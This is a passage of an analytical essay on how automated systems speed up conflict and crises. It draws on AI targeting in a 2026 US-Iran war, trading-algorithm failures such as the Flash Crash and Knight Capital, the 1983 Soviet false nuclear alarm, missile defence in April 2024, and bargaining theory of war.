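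Software could also do some of the checking. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up their errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent harm to civilians. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A computer could do this quickly for a thousand targets, and it is hard to think of a reason not to. But another warning will achieve little if commanders can ignore it too. The system would have to block approval of any target with old data until somebody had looked at a recent picture.

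Checks also require people to carry them out. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which is supposed to help forces avoid civilian deaths, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. These cuts and those to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office came before the war. Officials said that the center's remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike.

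### The talks before the war and the ceasefire

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while American and Iranian negotiators were still in talks. The negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February, with Oman as mediator. Afterwards Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, announced significant progress and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week.

A political decision ended these talks. The diplomats had planned another meeting in Vienna, and no incoming missile forced Trump to decide within minutes. The preselected target lists also show that the opening strikes were prepared in advance. Nobody can know whether the Vienna meeting would have produced a deal, but faster or slower targeting software would not have changed its date.

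Speed may have influenced the choice in a less direct way. A president who expects his forces to hit a thousand targets in a day may also expect a short war, and so see less reason to keep negotiating. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But there is no direct evidence that this expectation swayed Trump.

The pace of the opening attack also affected who was left to negotiate. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first 24 hours, and his son succeeded him. Khamenei had the final say over Iran's foreign policy, so any agreement would have needed his consent. A slower campaign might have given him a few days to offer terms, but the attackers could have chosen not to kill him even with fast software.

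Trump threatened much heavier attacks unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz by the evening of 7 April. Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire, which Trump announced shortly before the deadline. Fast targeting did not prevent leaders from stopping the campaign once they wanted to, and Trump himself had set the deadline that put pressure on the negotiators.

The ceasefire did not bring a lasting settlement. The United States was attacking Iran again by July. In late November, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the strait.

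## Trading algorithms: the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital

A flash war would need automated systems on both sides, each reacting to the other, and so far there has been no large battle of that kind to study. In the Iran war, American software helped officers choose targets but did not fight enemy machines. Writers on autonomous weapons therefore look at finance, where rival firms' programs have traded against each other at high speed for years. AI and Faith explains that Paul Scharre gives trading a chapter in his 2018 book *Army of None* because, like war, it involves fast contests between opponents in a complex, uncontrolled setting.

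The simplest example is a textbook about flies. In April 2011, Amazon's price for *The Making of a Fly* passed $23.6 million, according to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015). Two booksellers had left their pricing to software. One program always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, while the other always charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by:

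1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds. Undercutting a rival slightly is sensible, and charging more than a rival need not cause trouble. If the first program had charged only 1.001 times the other's price, the product of the two multipliers would have been just under 1 and the price would have drifted down. But neither bookseller could calculate that product without knowing the other's rule. One of them eventually noticed and stepped in before anybody bought the book.

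### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash involved the same kind of loop, with far more money at stake. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 that afternoon, with share prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's sales target was 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price.

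Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds and rarely hold anything for long. They soon tried to resell the contracts but found few other buyers, so they sold many of them to each other. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the market's volume from the previous minute, so it sold faster as this trading raised the volume. The company finished the sale in about 20 minutes instead of the roughly five hours it would normally have taken.

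The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, as programmed when waiting orders could have pushed the price too far at once. During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and more buyers appeared. The price then steadied and began to rise, although the seller kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

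The share market had no such pause. Many firms' programs shut themselves down when prices moved strangely, which protected those firms but left even fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a cent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 600 of them lost in five minutes. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

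CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, credited the pause in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) and in testimony. It pointed out that futures and shares had fallen almost in step until the pause, when futures stopped falling and shares did not. CME Group had an obvious interest in praising its own system, and this was a single event rather than an experiment, but it is still good evidence that a very short halt can help if it stops everyone at once. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by the authorities, but the exchange's own software imposed this pause, and the market-wide circuit breakers for shares did not trigger that day.

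The cause of the crash is still disputed. Scharre notes that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a CFTC official considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. *The Flash Crash*, a study of individual trade records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. They could still have made it worse, as the regulators thought. If so, the crash did not require their software to malfunction, and testing each program alone would not have revealed the danger.

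Regulators responded by adding circuit breakers that briefly halt trading in an individual stock when its price moves too quickly. Scharre wrote in 2016 that a handful tripped on an average day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. Sudden price swings therefore remained common, and the markets relied on halts to contain them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new scheme for small investors' orders, which the SEC had approved only on 3 July. Knight had to change its software to take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces what went wrong:

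1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it could no longer stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight's programmers reused Power Peg's old on-switch for the new software, which was meant to replace it. A technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
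4. On 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on, and Power Peg started up.

The server kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on the warning before trading opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares then accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Because nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

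Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Scharre describes the same difficulty at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. People supervising a fast system may not have time to understand a fault before they must act. They can still switch the system off, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

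The role of haste is less clear. Knight had four weeks between the scheme's approval and its start, but the SEC blamed missing procedures rather than rushing. Above all, it faulted Knight for not having a second person check the installation, a step that would surely have taken very little time. The missing test should have been run in 2005, when Knight faced no such deadline. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data, and had fixed only that particular problem.

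Knight even installed the software in stages, as The Fourth Law did when it first sent its drone guidance to a single Ukrainian unit. The Ukrainian soldiers used the guidance in combat immediately, but the orders that exposed Knight's fault did not arrive until 1 August. Releasing software in stages only helps if someone uses or at least inspects it between stages.

The Knight case is much stronger evidence about fast action. A clerk who repeated the same mistake once a minute would have made only 45 bad trades before somebody stopped him. The case also shows the limits of written rules. After the Flash Crash, the SEC required firms like Knight to install controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the requirement. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule.

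### From trading programs to swarms

Altmann and Sauer applied the lesson of the stock market to weapons in *Speed Kills* (2016) and developed the argument in their longer article a year later. They imagine a severe crisis in which two swarms of autonomous weapons operate close together. Either could destroy the other within seconds, so each side programs its swarm to fire before it is destroyed. A software bug, a sudden movement or sunlight that looks like a rocket's flame could then set off a "counterattack" against an enemy that has not attacked.

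Suppose two countries, North and South, have uncrewed boats three kilometres apart in a disputed strait. Their missiles fly at 600 metres per second, so they take five seconds to reach the other side's boats. Each side's software takes one second to respond and fires two missiles for every one it detects.

| Seconds | What happens | Missiles launched so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northern software mistakes sunlight on a wave for a missile launch | 0 |
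| 1 | North fires 2 | 2 |
| 2 | South detects them and fires 4 | 6 |
| 3 | North fires 8 | 14 |
| 4 | South fires 16 | 30 |
| 5 | North fires 32 | 62 |
| 6 | The first 2 missiles hit southern boats as South fires 64 more | 126 |

As with the textbook, the outcome depends on the two rules multiplied together. If each side fired only one missile for every one it detected, there would be six launches before the first missile hit. If South's boats had to wait 20 seconds for an officer's approval, North's first two missiles would hit and the exchange would probably stop there for the moment. But if North had launched a real, all-out surprise attack, South's boats might all be destroyed before the officer answered, so a government might automate the response even if it knew the risk.

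Neither side could rehearse this exchange, because armed forces keep their software and rules of engagement secret. Publishing the rules would make the outcome easier to predict, but it would also help an enemy exploit them. Scharre calls such exploitation behavioural hacking and suggests it may have contributed to the Flash Crash. A government that knew South's rule could use it to make the boats waste their missiles or look like the aggressor.

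Cyberattacks could follow the same pattern, without even the five seconds of flight. Defense One describes two countries whose defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion. Officials might want to stop the exchange, but whichever country stopped first would be exposed to further attacks. This scenario is also hypothetical. Scharre found no publicly known case of automated "hacking back" when he wrote *Army of None*, though he cautioned that it is hard to be sure in cyberspace.

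### How well the comparison holds

An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, which makes the pause safe for each trader because all the others stop too. In war, "there's no rough way to call timeout," Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast, repeating a point he had made in Foreign Policy (2018). An armed force can program its own weapons to pause, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends, but it can't make the enemy's weapons do the same.

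A flash war would be worse than a flash crash because it would be harder to reverse or stop. Exchanges can also cancel trades, and markets partly correct themselves, as on 6 May 2010, when prices fell far enough that investors saw bargains and bought. Nobody profits in a similar way from ending a missile war, although the two sides would eventually run out of missiles.

Other differences make a similar accident less likely with autonomous weapons. Trading programs act all day, so rare combinations of events come up fairly often, whereas most weapons are not firing most of the time. Scharre observes that crews have seldom used the automatic modes of warships and air-defence batteries in conflict. Altmann and Sauer accept that their argument does not apply when only one side has autonomous weapons, as in most recent American wars.

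The danger also depends on distance, and is greatest where weapons are already close together. If the boats were 300 kilometres apart, the same missiles would need more than eight minutes to arrive. Software could still fire back within a second, but South would have little reason to let it, because an officer could spend several minutes checking the warning and still respond before impact.

Even then, with sixty uncrewed boats wrecked, the two governments would not yet be at war and could decide what to do next, perhaps over several days. But North's computers would have recorded a launch by South, and South's would have recorded North firing first, so each government could sincerely blame the other. American regulators could partly settle such questions about the Flash Crash because they had time-stamped records of everyone's trades, but two hostile governments would be unlikely to share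 their records.

The argument still supports a narrower claim than the phrase "flash war" suggests. Automated forces at close quarters could turn a false alarm into a serious clash before anyone could step in, even if both sides' software worked as designed. Whether the clash then became a war would still depend on people, unless governments had also automated the decisions to escalate that far.

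Nobody has publicly documented a flash war. One of the closest real incidents is the 2003 clash between a Patriot battery and an American F-16, in which a machine and a pilot reacted to each other by mistake. The exchange ended after the pilot attacked once. Researchers studying how a longer exchange might unfold have had to rely on simulated crises.

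## Machines that could give leaders more time: the 1983 false alarm and the defence of Israel in 2024

The trading programs at Knight Capital acted faster than their supervisors could think, but a fast machine can also help people. It can detect an attack earlier, which gives leaders longer to decide what to do, or it can help stop the attack, so that they may not have to retaliate at once.

The Soviet Union built early-warning satellites to gain time in the first way, but in 1983 they gave a false warning of an American missile attack. Israel and its partners gained time in the second way in April 2024, when they shot down most of the drones and missiles that Iran fired at Israel.

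### The night of 26 September 1983

In the early 1980s, Soviet radars could detect American missiles only after they had risen above the horizon. That gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes to choose a response, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The Oko satellites, which joined the Soviet command system only in 1983, were meant to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes by spotting the hot exhaust of missiles as they left their silos.

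Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the screen changed to "missile strike".

Petrov described his next few minutes in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the country's leaders with less time. Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. But his instructions were to rely on the computer and use that group's reports only as support.

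Soviet ground radars also showed no attack, as Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* notes, but at first this was weak evidence. A missile would take 30 minutes to arrive, and radar could see it only for the last 15. Petrov said it took 23 minutes before he realised that nothing had happened. If he was counting from his decision, he decided roughly seven minutes after the first alarm, too early for the radars to have seen a real attack.

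He therefore had to judge the alarm mainly by whether it made sense. He expected an American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, not five. The alert also seemed suspiciously clear to him, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He still thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false when he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was viewing a missile base in Montana at a low angle across the Arctic. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the base and the satellite, and the clouds could then reflect its light towards the satellite. Forden and his co-authors think that each new reported launch was sunlight reflecting off another cloud. If so,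 all five reports had the same cause, and the later ones did not confirm the first.

Petrov believed that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service and that investigators blamed him to avoid admitting it. If he was right, the false alarm involved hurried development as well as hurried decisions. But he was defending his own conduct, and the alignment that caused the false alarm was rare enough that a longer trial might have missed it too. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that a reflection could not cause false readings on both at once.

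### How close it came to a launch

The BBC gives the popular account, in which Soviet protocol called for retaliation and Petrov may have saved the world by not passing the warning on. Horowitz also thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Chatham House says the American and Soviet arsenals were on near hair-trigger alert in 1983, with perhaps less room for error than ever.

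Pavel Podvig, a co-author of Forden's who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, disputes this on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He argues that the Soviet Union never planned to launch on a warning alone. It planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived, partly because its geography left too little time for anything else. The computer sent alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed this one. Podvig thinks the worst likely result was a preliminary command, which would have readied Soviet forces for a launch order, after which they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

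Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains how the Soviet system worked, whereas the popular version assumes it worked like the American one. But he accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command might also have been dangerous. American intelligence could have noticed Soviet forces preparing for war, leading the United States to raise its own alert level at a time when Soviet leaders already suspected that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

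Another computer program, VRYAN, was adding to those suspicions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used it to track the balance of power with the United States. VRYAN was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the Americans from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it information that matched what the leaders already believed, so its results reinforced their fears. A few extra minutes in a crisis would not have corrected this error, because it had built up slowly, when nobody was in a hurry.

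### American false alarms and a president's minutes

The United States had similar scares. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow reached the live warning screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard.

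Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard in night-time calls that 250 missiles were incoming, and then that 2,200 were. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Jimmy Carter, he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Historians have since questioned whether those calls were part of this incident. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm that day, and staff at radar sites confirmed that they saw no attack.

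The Pentagon blamed a failed computer chip worth 46 cents for a false missile warning in June 1980. NORAD's routine messages should have reported "000" missiles, but some of the zeros became twos, so that first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to President Carter, put the length of the 3 June incident at about 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a missile from the Soviet Union. Technicians then changed the software to recognise the error, but the change did not immediately identify a similar error three days later. Quick fixes work well on drones that soldiers fly every day, but they are much harder to check on a system designed for an event that almost never happens.

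Estimates of how long a president would have to decide vary, but all of them are short.

| Event | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from Russia to the United States | about 30 |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine nearer the coast | about 15 |
| President's decision, as Brzezinski understood it in 1979 | 3 to 7 |
| President's decision, in estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service | under 10 |
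| President's decision, in an estimate cited by NTI | at most 12 |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains why the president has so little of the half hour to decide. Officers must first identify the attack, assess it and brief the president. If the president wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land, the order must then reach the crews in time for them to carry it out. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says the launch process alone takes two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines.

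The president may lose some of the time available for a decision. In exercises and real alerts, emergency calls often failed to reach key advisers in time, according to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Sometimes the president could talk only to the head of Strategic Command, the officer who presents the options for a nuclear strike.

The deadline applies only to launching before the enemy's missiles arrive. No law imposes it, and American submarines could still retaliate afterwards. A critique from inside the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but argued that no president should have to as a matter of policy.

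### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a leader can gain by waiting for a second source. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that on a given night there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the enemy is attacking. A satellite detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. A radar, which works in a different way, sees 95% of attacks and wrongly reports one on only 1 night in 1,000. Over 100,000 such nights, the results would be:

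| What the leader knows | Nights with an attack | Nights without | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The satellite has raised an alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Satellite alarm, but the radar stays silent | 5 | 998 | 0.5% |
| Satellite alarm, and the radar confirms it | 94 | 1 | 99% |

The 9% in the second row comes from dividing the real alarms by all the alarms:

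99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

Even with such an accurate satellite, an alarm means only a 9% chance of a real attack, because real attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them ten to one. A leader who launched on the satellite's alarm alone would start a nuclear war by mistake about 10 times out of 11. Waiting for the radar would lower the estimated chance of a real attack to about 0.5% or raise it to about 99%, and either estimate is far more useful than 9%.

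This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. One alignment of the sun could produce all five of Oko's false reports, so five were hardly better evidence than one. If each report had carried an independent 1% chance of being false, all five would have been wrong only once in ten billion times, which may be why the computer's confidence appeared so high.

The second check also has to arrive before the deadline. If the radar can detect a missile only 15 minutes after launch and the leader must decide within ten, an empty radar screen at the deadline is no evidence of a false alarm. Faster missiles would make this problem worse, but moving the radar closer to the enemy or adding a second satellite with a different view would help.

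Waiting helps less in a crisis, when an attack is already more likely. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the satellite's alarm would raise it to 92%, and the radar's silence would lower it only to about 36%. The alarm would still probably be false, but few leaders would feel reassured. The scepticism that helped in November 1979 might have been missing during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

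Waiting is risky, however, if the attack is real. A country whose weapons are mostly in known silos might lose them, while one with submarines at sea would lose much less. One of the main findings of *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, is that forces able to survive an attack make it less urgent to decide during one. Submarines may therefore give a president more time to think than any improvement in computing. Chambers, Warden and colleagues also wanted to keep the option of launching quickly, because they thought it helps to deter an attack.

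### How automation could add time, or take it away

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that automation can give leaders more time if armed forces use it properly. Software can sort through far more sensor data than a watch officer can, so it can identify real threats and false signals sooner. It can carry orders quickly and without mistakes, even when the enemy is jamming communications. It can also shorten the launch process. Russia and the United States could reportedly each retarget all their missiles within ten seconds. But removing steps also removes chances for someone to notice a mistake.

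Horowitz made the same case for automated early warning in 2026 and added that leaders with more time might feel less pressure to respond to a false warning by striking first.

Oko shows both sides of this argument. Its satellites could roughly double the Soviet warning time, but they also produced a false alarm that the radars would not have given. The value of the extra 15 minutes depended on how Soviet leaders used them. If they waited for the radars, they gained time to prepare and lost little, but if they had acted on the satellites alone, they would have been safer with only the radars and half the warning.

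Modern AI might filter out known problems such as reflections from clouds, but it would have trouble with new ones. An algorithm learns from examples, and no recordings of a large nuclear attack exist. Its makers would have to train it on simulated attacks, which contain only what their designers thought to include. Older programs that follow fixed rules have the same weakness, because the people who write the rules don't know exactly what a real surprise attack would look like. Sullivan reports in *NTI Seminar* that Horowitz himself warned that automated warning could increase false alarms.

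Misplaced trust could also cancel out the benefit. In flight-simulator experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. Those with the aid missed problems it had not flagged and followed its advice when their training and other reliable instruments contradicted it.

In the calculation above, a watch officer is useful as a second sensor only if the officer relies on something other than the computer. Petrov relied on his own view of how the United States would start a war. An officer who only repeats what is on the screen adds no information, however many minutes the system allows. Horowitz also fears that governments confident in their algorithms will employ fewer watch officers, or none.

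People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz expects overconfidence in a new technology to give way to a "trust gap", in which people remember its early failures and ignore the technology even after it has improved. A warning system that correctly identified a false alarm would then be no help, because nobody would believe it. He suggests that slightly too much doubt could still be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

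A well-designed display can help people judge how far to trust a machine. Oko's sensor had detected a flash of infrared light, but the screen displayed "launch" and then "missile strike", as if the cause of the flash were known. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that "flash" would have been better. The officer would need a little longer to interpret that word, but would probably make a better decision.

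The Soviet Union also tried to give its leaders more time by developing a system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers disagree about how automatic it was and whether it ever fully entered service. In most accounts, leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait between about 15 minutes and an hour before passing the power to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. It was reportedly meant to reassure Soviet leaders that somebody would retaliate even after their deaths, so that they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

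Automation could give leaders more time, but a government could also use similar technology to frighten an opponent. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones. Some evidence, though inconsistent, also suggested that threats became more credible or effective when an automated system would carry them out. A leader who wanted to win a confrontation might therefore choose automation because it removes the chance to reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz strongly advise against building such systems. Proposals for keeping people in control of nuclear launches try to rule out this use of automation while allowing automation that improves warning.

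### The Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024

Missile defence gives leaders time in a different way, by reducing the harm an attack does. On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed several senior Revolutionary Guard officers. Iran retaliated on the night of 13–14 April with its first direct attack on Israel from Iranian territory. Israel's military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles.

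The drones needed hours to reach Israel, the cruise missiles perhaps two hours and the ballistic missiles only about 12 minutes. Israel and its partners also expected the attack and had aircraft and ships in position. Several countries closed their airspace to airliners, so crews were much less likely to mistake an airliner for an attacker, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

Pilots from several countries shot down many of the slow drones. American forces alone destroyed more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles. People could identify many of these targets before firing, and the engagements did not require them to decide within seconds.

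Automated fire control mattered most against the ballistic missiles. Israel's Arrow interceptors made most of the interceptions, and two American destroyers with newer versions of Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes, also took part. Software combines the radar tracks, predicts where each missile will land and calculates which interceptor can reach it and when to launch. No crew could do that by hand for dozens of missiles within 12 minutes. Public accounts do not make clear how many of the shots a person approved individually, so the attack does not show whether a person approving each shot would have been fast enough.

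Israel announced that the defenders had intercepted 99% of the weapons. That figure combines slow drones with fast missiles and probably flatters the hardest part of the defence. American officials told reporters that at least nine ballistic missiles got through and hit two air bases, and that about half of those Iran tried to fire had failed at launch or crashed on the way. If 60 of the 120 actually arrived and nine hit, the defence stopped:

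(60 − 9) ÷ 60 = 85%

This is a rough estimate, since some of the missiles that crashed might have counted as interceptions. Even 85% was an impressive result, and the damage was slight. Falling debris badly injured a seven-year-old girl from a Bedouin community in southern Israel, who was the only serious casualty.

President Joe Biden spoke to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that night. According to a White House official, he advised Netanyahu to "take the win" and said the United States would not join a counterattack. Iran's mission to the United Nations had already said that the matter could be "deemed concluded". Israel waited until 19 April, then struck an air-defence radar near the Iranian city of Isfahan. Iran played down the damage and did not retaliate.

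### Whether interception bought restraint

There is good evidence that the successful defence made Israel's response smaller. Three senior Israeli officials told the New York Times that their government had given up plans for a much larger attack. They cited pressure from allies and the interception of most of the Iranian weapons. Biden's advice to Netanyahu to take the win also depended on the interceptions, since he could hardly have given it if hundreds of Israelis had died.

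Restraint had other causes besides the interceptions. Iran's statement gave Israel a way to stop, and slow drones gave everyone hours to prepare. The United States could also influence Israel because American forces had helped to defend it. Without these conditions, missile defence might have achieved less.

The restraint lasted less than six months. On 1 October 2024, after Israel had killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's most important ally in Lebanon, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles. This time it sent no slow drones ahead of them, and dozens of missiles got through. Israel responded 25 days later with a much heavier attack than its April one, hitting Iranian air defences and missile factories. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day war against Iran, during which American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In February 2026 the United States and Israel started a larger war.

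Given those wars, the defence in April 2024 delayed a full war by 14 months. The delay was still valuable, because a full war in April might have killed many people who lived through those months, and because a delay gives governments a chance to settle a dispute. But the interceptions did not affect Iran's nuclear programme or its support for armed groups, which Israel regarded as the reasons to fight.

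A strong defence may even have made the later wars easier to start. A government that expects to stop most of an enemy's missiles can expect retaliation to harm fewer of its own people if it attacks. Israel's leaders must have considered this in June 2025, although they had other reasons to act, including the damage Israel had done to Iran's air defences the previous October. The protection also weakens in a long war, because interceptors take far longer to build than to fire. Governments are therefore most likely to gain time from missile defence in a short exchange that both sides already want to end.

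Lack of time does not explain why the later wars began. American and Iranian negotiators had planned a sixth round of nuclear talks for 15 June 2025, two days after Israel attacked. When war began again in February 2026, they were due to meet in Vienna within days.

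## Time to negotiate: July 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis

Most settlements take time to negotiate. Officials need to check their facts, and leaders often come to prefer something other than their first idea. Offers have to reach the other government, which then has to agree on a reply. Both sides also need terms they can defend at home, which sometimes means keeping part of the deal secret. Time alone doesn't produce a settlement, however, and governments sometimes go to war with talks still scheduled, as the United States and Israel did in February 2026.

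Historians have detailed records of how leaders used the few days they had in the July 1914 crisis, which ended in a world war, and in the October 1962 crisis, which ended in a deal.

### When a settlement can hold

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments fight when war is costly and a deal could leave both sides better off. One reason he gives is the advantage of attacking first.

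Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A will keep to a settlement only if its share is at least what it could expect from a surprise attack, after subtracting the costs of war. The same goes for B. A settlement that satisfies both exists only if:

A's chance of winning if it strikes first − A's chance if B strikes first < A's costs + B's costs

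In this example, war costs each side 0.15.

| | Small advantage in striking first | Large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning if A strikes first | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| A's chance of winning if B strikes first | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Smallest share A will accept | 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 |
| Largest share B will let A have | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Settlements that hold | A gets between 0.40 and 0.60 | None |

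Even with the large advantage, both countries would prefer an equal split to a war in which both attacked at once. The split gives each 0.50, while an evenly matched war gives each 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. But either could get 0.55 by attacking first, so neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

More time to talk would not remove the incentive to strike first, and every extra day would give each side another chance to attack. To reduce that incentive, the two countries would have to change their forces, for example by moving them further apart or making them harder to destroy. Fast weapons can make the incentive stronger. If uncrewed boats three kilometres from an enemy could sink its whole fleet before anyone responded, striking first would bring a large advantage.

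Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every settlement. More commonly, he thinks, it leaves fewer possible settlements, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. One such obstacle is that a government knows how willing it is to fight but has good reason to exaggerate, so its rival discounts what it says. Actions that a bluffing government would be reluctant to take, such as calling up an army, are more convincing, but they also make war more likely.

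Powell (2006) extends this reasoning to large, rapid shifts in power. A country that expects to be much weaker next month may prefer to fight now, because it can't rely on its rival to honour today's terms once the balance has changed.

### From Sarajevo to general war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and had Germany's support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally.

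Austria-Hungary took 25 days to deliver its ultimatum, then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the ultimatum was essentially ready by 12 July. The Austrians held it back because France's president and prime minister were about to visit St Petersburg, where they could have agreed on a joint response with the Russians. When the French departure slipped by about an hour, Berlin sent word to Vienna to deliver the note at 6 p.m. on 23 July.

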